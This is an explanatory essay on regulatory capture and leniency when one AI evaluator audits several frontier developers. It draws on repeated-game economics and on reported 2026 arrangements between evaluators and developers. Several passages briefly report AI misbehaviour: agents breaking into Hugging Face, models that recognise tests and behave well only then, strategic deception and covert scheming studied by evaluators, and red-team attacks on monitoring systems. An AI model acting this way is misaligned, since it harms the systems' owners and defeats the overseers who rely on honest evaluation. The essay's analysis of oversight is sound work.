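# Regulatory capture and leniency when one evaluator audits several AI developers

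## What does it mean for one evaluator to be lenient toward several AI developers?

In third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence, an outside organisation tests an AI company's models or reviews its safety practices. The companies, called *developers*, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. The outside organisations, called *evaluators*, test models for dangerous skills such as hacking or weapons biology, look for deceptive behaviour, and check whether a developer's precautions work. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, says there are a few dozen evaluators worldwide. Presumably fewer have access to unreleased models. So the same evaluator often works with two, three or four competing developers.

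An evaluator that audits several AI developers has a reason to be lenient, since it would like each of them to invite it back. For half a century, economists have studied much the same temptation among bank supervisors, accountants, credit rating agencies and inspectors. *Overseer* is the general word for all of them, including evaluators.

### Capture, leniency and repeated dealings

An overseer is *captured* when it serves the interests of those it oversees rather than the public's. For example, a captured aviation regulator might keep new airlines out to protect the existing ones.

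The idea of regulatory capture owes most to the economist George Stigler and his 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. Stigler argued that industries as a rule obtain regulation for themselves and shape it to their own benefit, whereas the common view before him was that governments regulate to protect the public, whether they do it well or badly. Industries seek regulation because the state has the power to coerce, which no firm has. The state can pay subsidies, shut out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Each firm can gain a lot from these favours, while each consumer loses too little to have a good reason to find out about them, so the firms organise and the consumers mostly don't. In return, the industry gives politicians votes and campaign money, which can be perfectly legal. One of Stigler's cases was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had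 not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

Only part of this carries over to AI evaluation. The stakes are still lopsided, because a developer cares intensely about a report on its own model, while most of the public will never read it. But an evaluator has no coercive power to use on a developer's behalf and cannot keep a rival off the market. It can give a developer a reassuring report, which is valuable only as long as other people believe it.

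*Leniency* is a milder finding, or a weaker search for problems, than the evidence or the overseer's own standard calls for. It can occur in a single piece of work, whereas capture describes a whole relationship. A restaurant inspector who sees mouse droppings and writes "minor issue" is lenient, and so is one who decides not to open the storeroom. *Stringency* is how hard an overseer looks at a firm and how strictly it judges what it finds. If two testers have the same pass mark, a tester who spends four weeks on a model is more stringent than one who spends four days.

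Most of the relevant economics uses a *repeated game*, a model in which the same parties deal with each other many times, so how one party acts now affects how the others treat it later. An evaluator that writes a harsh report on one of a developer's models may not be given access to the next one. How much that matters to the evaluator depends on its *discount factor*, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next period relative to the present one. With δ = 0.9, access worth 100 next year counts as 90 today, and the same access in every future year counts as 90 + 81 + 72.9 + … = δ × 100 / (1 − δ) = 900. With δ = 0.5, the total is only 100. A patient evaluator, one with a high δ, therefore has more to lose when a developer ends their *engagement*, the continuing working relationship between the two. But it also has more to lose from a ruined public reputation, so we can't predict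 from its patience alone whether it will be lenient or strict.

### Why a report may be mild

The definition of leniency covers the result and does not specify a motive. A mild report can come from dependence, honest error or lack of access, and each needs a different remedy.

The capture literature is about leniency caused by dependence, in which the evaluator needs something from the developer and softens its work to keep it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how far AI systems can act on their own, takes no payment for its assessments. But according to NPR, it disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint study of four developers, that its need for good working relationships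 had affected some of its judgment calls.

An evaluator can also miss problems through honest error. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, with six days on site in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team had so much material that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three investigators later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A team in that position could overlook something serious without wanting to please anyone. Errors can also arise because some models recognise that they are being tested. In the list of assessments in *Scheming research*, the evaluator Apollo Research reports that Meta's Muse Spark showed the highest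 rate of this awareness it had yet seen. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test could get a clean report even from a completely independent evaluator.

The third cause is that the evaluator was not able to see enough. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the Astra model before release, but NPR reports that it got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

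In principle, the different causes of leniency should produce different patterns in an evaluator's reports. If the cause is dependence, reports should be mildest for the developers that have the most to withhold. Plain mistakes should make some reports too harsh and others too mild, regardless of what each developer supplies, although errors caused by test-aware models will lean toward mildness. If the cause is limited access, longer and deeper evaluations should find more problems. In practice, these causes overlap. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that evaluators can only choose what terms to accept. If an evaluator settles for four days of access because it fears getting none, its dependence is causing its access problem. SecureBio's search was weaker than the standard calls for, which strictly meets the definition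 of leniency. But SecureBio also narrowed the scope of its assessment and disclosed the shortfall, which is roughly the opposite of what a captured evaluator would do.

### One overseer, several firms

The usual model has one overseer, who decides how hard to look, and one firm, which decides whether to comply, conceal or offer something in return. Nobody else's behaviour affects these decisions. Adding AI developers changes this model because each new relationship is not simply a copy of the first.

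When one evaluator audits several developers, how it treats one can affect its work with the others. If the public learns that it was lenient toward developer A, its favourable reports on B and C also lose value. The evaluator therefore risks losing every engagement at once, which gives it a reason to be honest. But if it is harsh on A, B and C may expect the same treatment and can tighten their terms before the next round, which gives it a reason to be lenient. A model with only one developer leaves out both effects.

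How closely an evaluator examines one developer can also depend on what has just gone wrong at another, even if the evaluator favours neither. People who can do this work are scarce, and the time that a *reviewer* (an individual who carries out assessments) spends on one developer is not available for another. In October 2026 Reuters reported that six METR employees had hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic. The next month Apollo Research announced a team of six that would work inside OpenAI for four months (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

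Two AI developers that share an evaluator may also be rivals. They sell similar products to the same customers and court the same investors, so a harsh finding about one benefits the other. Each would like the evaluator to be tough on its competitor, whereas water companies in different towns have little interest in how strictly an inspector treats the others. Each developer can also complain of unequal treatment, and the evaluator holds confidential information about both.

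### Who assesses whom

The evaluators' own lists and the developers' announcements show the overlaps. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations done in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic, the latest on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The joint study earlier that year also included Google and Meta. Apollo's list covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

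In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the British and American government institutes and Pattern Labs, a security testing company now called Irregular. The two institutes had also jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has since added agreements with three more companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

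| Evaluator | Main subject | Developers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomous action, loss of control | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | METR; METR |
| Apollo Research | Scheming (covert pursuit of goals) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | Apollo Research |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI | ITPro |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models | OpenAI | ITPro |
| SecureBio | Biological risks | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic; NPR |
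| Irregular | Cybersecurity | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | Future of Life Institute; ITPro |
| UK AI Security Institute | Security and other severe risks | OpenAI, Anthropic | Future of Life Institute for OpenAI |
| CAISI (US) | National security risks | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Tech Policy Press |

The evidence for Irregular's links to Anthropic and Meta comes from ITPro, which traced AI incidents at both companies, and at OpenAI, to misconfigurations on Irregular's side.

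The relationships in the table vary a good deal in depth. METR has something close to an employee's access at Anthropic, while SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. But every evaluator in the table has worked with OpenAI, and six of the eight have also worked with Anthropic, so these two companies matter to nearly the whole field.

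All of this is voluntary. Audit laws may change that, but none compelled the engagements in the table. The nearest thing to a general promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the accord's four layers of control for each company: internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft, whose chief executive attended the meeting with Trump, did not sign. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’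 accord* quotes the text as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single method of testing. This is the important gap for leniency, because each signatory picks its own evaluator. A developer that disagrees with one evaluator can switch to another and still keep its promise.

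### An evaluator is not a regulator

Unlike a bank supervisor, which can fine a bank or close it, an evaluator cannot fine a developer or forbid it from doing anything. It can publish what it found and leave customers, investors, journalists and legislators to react. It can also decline to give a formal assessment, as Apollo did in February 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Even publication depends on the developer's agreement. METR stressed that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 was not an audit, because it had worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Terms have since improved, but unevenly. Reuters reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's findings but cannot veto them, while evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, including SecureBio, still need approval to publish.

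A developer can refuse an evaluator access, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor. Refusal puts unreleased models, training records and internal incidents out of the evaluator's reach, and much of the risk may lie there. Evaluators can still test released models, as METR has done with DeepSeek and Qwen models without any help from the companies. Economic models of regulation usually assume that the overseer can threaten the firm with a penalty of known size. With AI evaluators, much of the threat comes from the developer, which can withhold access, and the penalty for doing so is a public reaction whose size the evaluator does not control. Government institutes also depend on developers' cooperation. Tech Policy Press notes that CAISI works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

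Shared clients give evaluators an opportunity to be lenient, but none of this proves that any evaluator has been. Evaluators have published many findings that a developer would not have chosen. METR's *Updates* list two three-week exercises, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October, in which testers attacked the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found new vulnerabilities. Apollo wrote in May 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In November 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was calling for a slower pace, METR published an estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before.

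Unflattering findings don't rule out leniency either, because a report can include bad news and leave out worse. Showing leniency requires comparing the report with what the evidence warranted. That means seeing the evidence, having a second evaluator examine the same model, or waiting for events to show that the first evaluator was too mild. For example, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed figures, so an outsider cannot tell whether METR's published estimate is milder than the data would support.

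## What can an AI developer give to or withhold from its evaluator?

A developer controls at least eight things that its evaluator may want: fees, computing credits, access to models, interviews with staff, initial selection, renewal, permission to publish, and future jobs. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms with evaluators are the best documented. Evaluators differ in which of these they accept, and one that takes no money can still depend on a developer for nearly everything else.

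### Money and computing credits

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all of its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, and some of them decline. The company says that no payment depends on the result, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract next year still has a reason to please its client.

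Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should earn a fair market price, as their counterparts in older industries do, and it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay one. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

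METR does not charge developers. Its funding comes from donations by foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and from a small contract with the European AI Office. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Elizabeth Barnes, who heads METR, presents this as a matter of independence, since part of METR's job is to judge developers' arguments about their own safety.

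METR accepts a lot of free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure the use of their models. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and says that these companies have given it access and tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* mentions that companies also provided computing credits for METR's early, informal evaluations. A developer that fell out with METR could therefore also make METR's other research more expensive by withdrawing this support.

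Apollo loses revenue when it loses a client, while METR can lose access to a developer and still keep its donors, at least at first. But many of those donors presumably give because METR has inside access to the companies, so losing that access for long could eventually cost it money too.

Developers can also offer business unrelated to evaluation. Accenture, whose AI arm Faculty evaluates Anthropic's models, has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases on the evaluation work did not address the possible conflict of interest. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, far more than any plausible evaluation fee, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

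### Access to models and staff

By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models that are ready for release or close to it. When OpenAI thinks a test requires more, it can provide early versions, versions that answer harmful requests, or the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The developer also sets the timetable. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

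A developer can also hand over records late. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they ended up spending six days there over three visits, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The researchers praised the access they eventually got, and the delay may have been innocent, but they would have missed those transcripts if they had finished on schedule.

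Staff are useful because they know what an outsider has failed to ask about, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She adds that none of OpenAI's new assessors can read employees' conversations on the company's internal Slack.

### Selection, renewal and later jobs

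Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

There is less evidence about renewal. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after SecureBio finishes its current review. SecureBio therefore has something to gain from a review that Anthropic likes, whether or not Anthropic intends this. OpenAI describes its November agreements as a first phase and expects to deepen them. Neither company's statement gives an evaluator a right to continue.

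A developer might also try to control whom else its evaluator works for. One idea in the negotiations that Reuters described was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but an evaluator with only one client has no other source of work if that client is displeased.

A developer can offer jobs, which matter more to individual reviewers than to their employers. Barnes says that METR has to compete with frontier developers to hire the people it needs. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. METR has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and that some of the people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. This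 suggests that reviewers and developers' staff belong to one small labour market, but it doesn't show that any reviewer softened a finding in the hope of a job.

### Permission to publish

Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, an evaluator must submit its work to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI's confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and whatever the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. If an evaluator found a dangerous skill in an unreleased model, that finding would therefore be confidential.

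OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, and Lucas Sato of METR later listed what had been removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's position toward some evaluators had shifted by 8 October.

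Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions accurately, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

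These replies don't show how much control the companies first asked for, but they do show that the disagreement is now about redaction. Neither company claims a right to rewrite an established evaluator's conclusions, but both claim a *redaction right*, a contractual right to remove certain information from the published report. This is a problem because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For instance, details of how a developer trained a model are commercially valuable, but they may also explain why the model deceives people.

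### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. The six METR employees inside the company have roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, but Reuters reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the neural network). Anthropic can make narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR may question a redaction publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

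This right to object gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, since a public complaint from METR would be embarrassing. However, readers would have to decide whom to believe without seeing the redacted passage.

METR is on the highest of three tiers. OpenAI has no such tiers, but its agreement with Apollo makes a useful comparison:

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
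| Anthropic, middle tier | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly dispute redactions |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | Employee-like | Similar to the middle tier |
| OpenAI's agreement with Apollo | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI approves | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain their effect |

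An evaluator on the lowest tier has the most reason to worry about Anthropic's opinion of it, because it needs permission to publish now and may want promotion to a higher tier later. METR already has most of what Anthropic offers, although it could still lose it.

### OpenAI's terms

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to follow Anthropic in giving evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November are narrower, and each evaluator has its own assignment.

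Apollo's team of six has four months to examine whether models might covertly work against their developer. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not elicit it, that it has not happened during use inside OpenAI, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo plans one report on training and one on the other three claims, and both will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

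METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.) METR sets its own priorities within that run, and it has a preliminary agreement to retest OpenAI's monitoring of its AI systems. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training, according to ITPro. Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training runs and publish some of what it learns.

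OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information looks bad. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee OpenAI hasn't chosen contacts the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

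Under an *attestation rule*, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not repeat the engineer's claim. The rule guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also means that Apollo cannot publish a true claim without OpenAI's confirmation if no records support it.

 

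Seven weeks before the agreement, Apollo Research had argued that meaningful outside testing requires giving evaluators the same access as employees. It then accepted less access than that and called the pilot an ambitious first step.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

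### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer can also affect what its staff tell evaluators without changing any contract. In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job, and believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni similarly says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual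 property. Both feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter describes and denies that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It did not give more specific reasons, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

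An outsider can't tell who is right. A company may have good legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal, but it would also benefit from silence if the stated reason were a pretext. OpenAI signed with METR the following month, so the break the researchers feared did not happen. But an employee who has watched this dispute might reasonably tell an evaluator less, even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. The researchers' letter asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* treats that request as an early test of the company's intentions.

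### METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research

METR's November 2026 report is a partial test of what an evaluator can say about a developer it depends on. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and METR interviewed Anthropic staff. Scripps News quotes the report's finding that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR's best guess was that AI itself explained much of the acceleration, but it warned that the effect might be limited to well-specified tasks.

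It isn't clear how unwelcome this was. A company about to sell shares may not mind hearing that its products are improving twice as fast, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". That finding was less comfortable because it was a criticism of the company's candour, but Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing it.

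ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR submitted about 100 pages and says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This argument is serious and would apply even if Anthropic had nothing embarrassing to hide.

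But redactions of this kind also reduce a lenient evaluator's risk of *exposure*, the public discovery of its leniency, because readers who can't see the evidence can't discover that a conclusion was too mild. METR's report shows that an evaluator can still publish criticism under these conditions.

### What a harsh finding could cost

Much of a developer's influence on how harsh an evaluator decides to be depends on two quantities: the value to the evaluator of continuing the engagement, *V*, and how much a harsh finding raises the chance that the engagement ends, *p*. The evaluator's expected loss from being harsh is *p* × *V*. If continuing the engagement is worth 900 and a harsh finding raises the chance of it ending by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 90. This simple version ignores that developers can also reduce access gradually.

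Nobody has measured either quantity. Fees make up only part of *V*, and OpenAI's contract excerpts make the contract's terms confidential. For METR, *V* also includes tokens, data and the good it thinks its access does for the public, none of which has an obvious price.

The evidence on *p*, the chance that a critical finding ends an engagement, comes from a handful of cases. In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic for summarising a staff survey in a way that counted a missing answer as a negative one (METR, 2026), and by October METR had wider access. METR reported on the Hugging Face attack in August and made an agreement with OpenAI in November. These cases don't rule out a high *p*. Even if each finding had a 50% chance of ending the engagement, there would still have been a 25% chance that neither did.

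These cases also leave out anything that evaluators toned down before publication. METR and Redwood told readers of the Hugging Face report that they had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said their judgment calls had been influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An evaluator's estimate of *p* can affect its report even if no developer has ever carried out the threat.

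## How can repeated dealings make an overseer lenient without a bribe?

An overseer that expects to deal with a firm again may do better by staying on good terms with it than by reporting honestly, even if the firm never pays the overseer anything. Economists developed this idea gradually, starting from models in which the firm paid the overseer.

### The trouble with bribes

Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, treat capture as a problem of hidden information. Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, explain how models of this kind work. There is a government, a regulator and a firm, and the firm knows its own costs but the government doesn't. Suppose costs are either 6 or 10 per unit. A government that needs the product and doesn't know which cost is true may have to pay 10, so a firm with costs of 6 keeps an extra 4 on every unit.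 The regulator sometimes finds evidence of the true cost, and if it reports that the cost is 6, the government pays less. The firm would therefore be willing to give the regulator as much as its entire extra profit to withhold that evidence.

Laffont and Tirole conclude that the government should respond by reducing what the firm has at stake. For example, the government can let the firm keep less of any money it saves, although this also gives the firm less reason to save. They also find that an interest group has more power when it benefits from the government being ignorant than when it benefits from the government being well informed.

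An evaluator that finds a dangerous skill in an unreleased model is in a similar position to this regulator, because it knows something that the public doesn't and that the developer may prefer to keep quiet. But in AI evaluation, no government sets both the developer's stakes and the evaluator's pay, so nobody can apply Laffont and Tirole's remedy.

No court will enforce a deal in which a firm pays a regulator for silence. Pflüger (2020) points out in *Soft regulatory capture* that models with an explicit side deal have to assume that the parties can enforce it anyway. In a single meeting, they probably can't. If the firm pays first, the regulator can take the money and report honestly, and if the regulator stays silent first, the firm can refuse to pay. Albino, Hu and Bar-Yam (2013) explain in *Corporations and Regulators* that neither side starts because each expects the other to cheat.

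Repeated dealings can enforce an exchange of favours without a court. A party that cheats today loses the other's favours next year, and this may be enough to stop either from cheating. If the favour is legal, as access to an unreleased model is, the parties don't need to hide it or even discuss it.

### When leniency pays

In a simple model with one evaluator and one developer, the developer grants access worth *v* to the evaluator each period, and the evaluator then writes its report. We assume for now that there is always something bad to report. A lenient report reduces the evaluator's expected reputation by *c*, the chance of exposure multiplied by the damage exposure would do. A harsh report causes no immediate loss, but the developer never grants access again.

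An evaluator that is lenient every time gets *v* − *c* in each period, which adds up to (*v* − *c*) / (1 − δ) once it discounts the future. An evaluator that is harsh gets *v* once, since it already has this period's access, and nothing afterwards. Leniency therefore pays if

(*v* − *c*) / (1 − δ) ≥ *v*

which simplifies to

*c* ≤ δ*v*.

Leniency is worthwhile only if the reputational damage from one lenient report does not exceed the discounted value of the next period's access. Let *v* = 10 and *c* = 8. At δ = 0.9, δ*v* is 9 and leniency is worthwhile, because permanent leniency is worth 20 and harshness is worth 10. At δ = 0.7, δ*v* is 7 and leniency is not worthwhile, because its permanent value falls to about 6.7 while harshness is still worth 10.

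The discount factor also depends on how often the two sides meet. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) suggests reading a low δ as infrequent contact. An evaluator with a yearly δ of 0.9 that sees a developer only once every three years has an effective δ of about 0.73, which in this example is low enough to keep it honest. Frontier developers release models several times a year, so their evaluators have a higher effective δ and are more tempted to be lenient.

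Two of the assumptions matter a lot. One is that every period brings bad news. If a serious problem turns up in only one period out of five, the largest *c* at which leniency is worthwhile rises from 9 to about 32 (with *v* = 10 and δ = 0.9). This is because one harsh report would lose the evaluator many periods of access, and in most of those periods honesty and friendliness don't conflict. So an evaluator can be honest nearly all the time and still have a strong reason to be lenient about the rare serious problem.

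The other assumption is that a harsh report always ends the relationship. If there is again a problem in every period, but a harsh report ends access only half the time, the limit on *c* falls from 9 to about 8.2, so the evaluator with *c* = 8 is still lenient. If a harsh report ends access only 10% of the time, the limit falls to about 4.7 and the same evaluator is honest. A developer's threat can therefore work even when it is quite unreliable, at least on a patient evaluator.

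The cost *c* is harder to estimate. Albino and colleagues break the regulator's cost of collusion into the risk of detection, the money and standing it could lose, and its integrity. They contrast contaminated food, where people fall ill and the press investigates, with complex financial derivatives, which most of the public can't follow. AI evaluation is probably more like derivatives until a model causes visible harm. Integrity matters because an evaluator that hates misleading people will dislike being lenient even if nobody finds out. Patience usually raises *c* as well as δ*v*.

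### When the developer's threat is credible

So far we have assumed that the developer ends access automatically. In practice, a developer will carry out its threat to end access only if it prefers having no evaluator, or a different one, to having an honest one.

Suppose the developer expects to lose 20 in sales and investor confidence if its evaluator reports honestly, and 12 from customers' suspicion if it has no evaluator. It would rather have no evaluator, so its threat to drop the evaluator is credible. If it would lose 30 from suspicion, it would keep the honest evaluator, and the threat is not credible. But if it can hire a milder evaluator and lose only 5, the threat becomes credible again. The White House accord leaves its signatories free to make this switch.

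A developer with safe models has less reason to threaten an evaluator, because it expects good reports, and a good report is worth more from an evaluator with a record of honesty. The threat is most credible from developers that expect bad reports, and reports on those developers matter most to the public.

A bluff can also succeed, because an evaluator has to decide how harsh to be before it learns what the developer will do.

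### Does capture grow with age?

*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) was one of the first papers to derive capture from repeated dealings between an interest group and a regulator. The government, the regulator and the firm meet repeatedly, so side deals have to hold up without a court. The government commits in advance to how much the firm will produce in each period. According to De Chiara and Schwarz's summary, output then moves further from the efficient level over time.

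The reason is probably that a side deal depends on the favours still to come. If the government cuts output in year ten, it shrinks the favours that could sustain a deal in any of the nine years before. A cut in year one can't weaken any earlier deals, so the government saves its cuts for later.

In Martimort's model, the government designs the rules so that capture doesn't happen, and the inefficiency it accepts to prevent capture grows over time. People often take this to mean that agencies become captured as they get old, which is not strictly accurate. Jean Tirole had earlier sketched a more direct argument, which *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) relays, that trust builds up over a long relationship and each side can threaten to reveal the other's past favours.

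No government plans an evaluator's relationship with a developer in this way, so Martimort's result doesn't transfer directly. In the simpler model, an evaluator becomes more lenient as it ages only if *v* rises or *c* falls. *v* may well rise, since an evaluator like METR has much more access to lose than it had in 2023. But METR also has a bigger reputation to damage, which raises *c*. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

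### Jobs as a delayed reward

De Chiara and Schwarz ask how a firm can capture officials who each deal with it only once. In their model, a firm needs permission to sell a series of products, some of which are dangerous. A new official examines each product and can hide proof of danger but can't invent it. The official then leaves the agency and may get a job offer from the firm.

A firm can give a lenient official a well-paid job. Later officials can see this and learn that the firm rewards leniency, so nobody has to make an agreement. The firm can always tell a court that it hired the person for their skills. A secret bribe promised in return for a favourable report would fail here, because later officials could see the report but not whether the firm paid. The firm would gain nothing by keeping its promise, so it wouldn't keep it, and the officials know this.

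Only the firm's patience matters here, because the firm pays a high salary now in return for favours from officials it hasn't met yet. De Chiara and Schwarz prove that capture can't happen if the firm's discount factor is below a certain minimum. With the numbers they use for their graph, the minimum is about 0.23, so the firm doesn't have to be very patient, although in that example the official loses little by hiding the evidence compared with what the firm gains.

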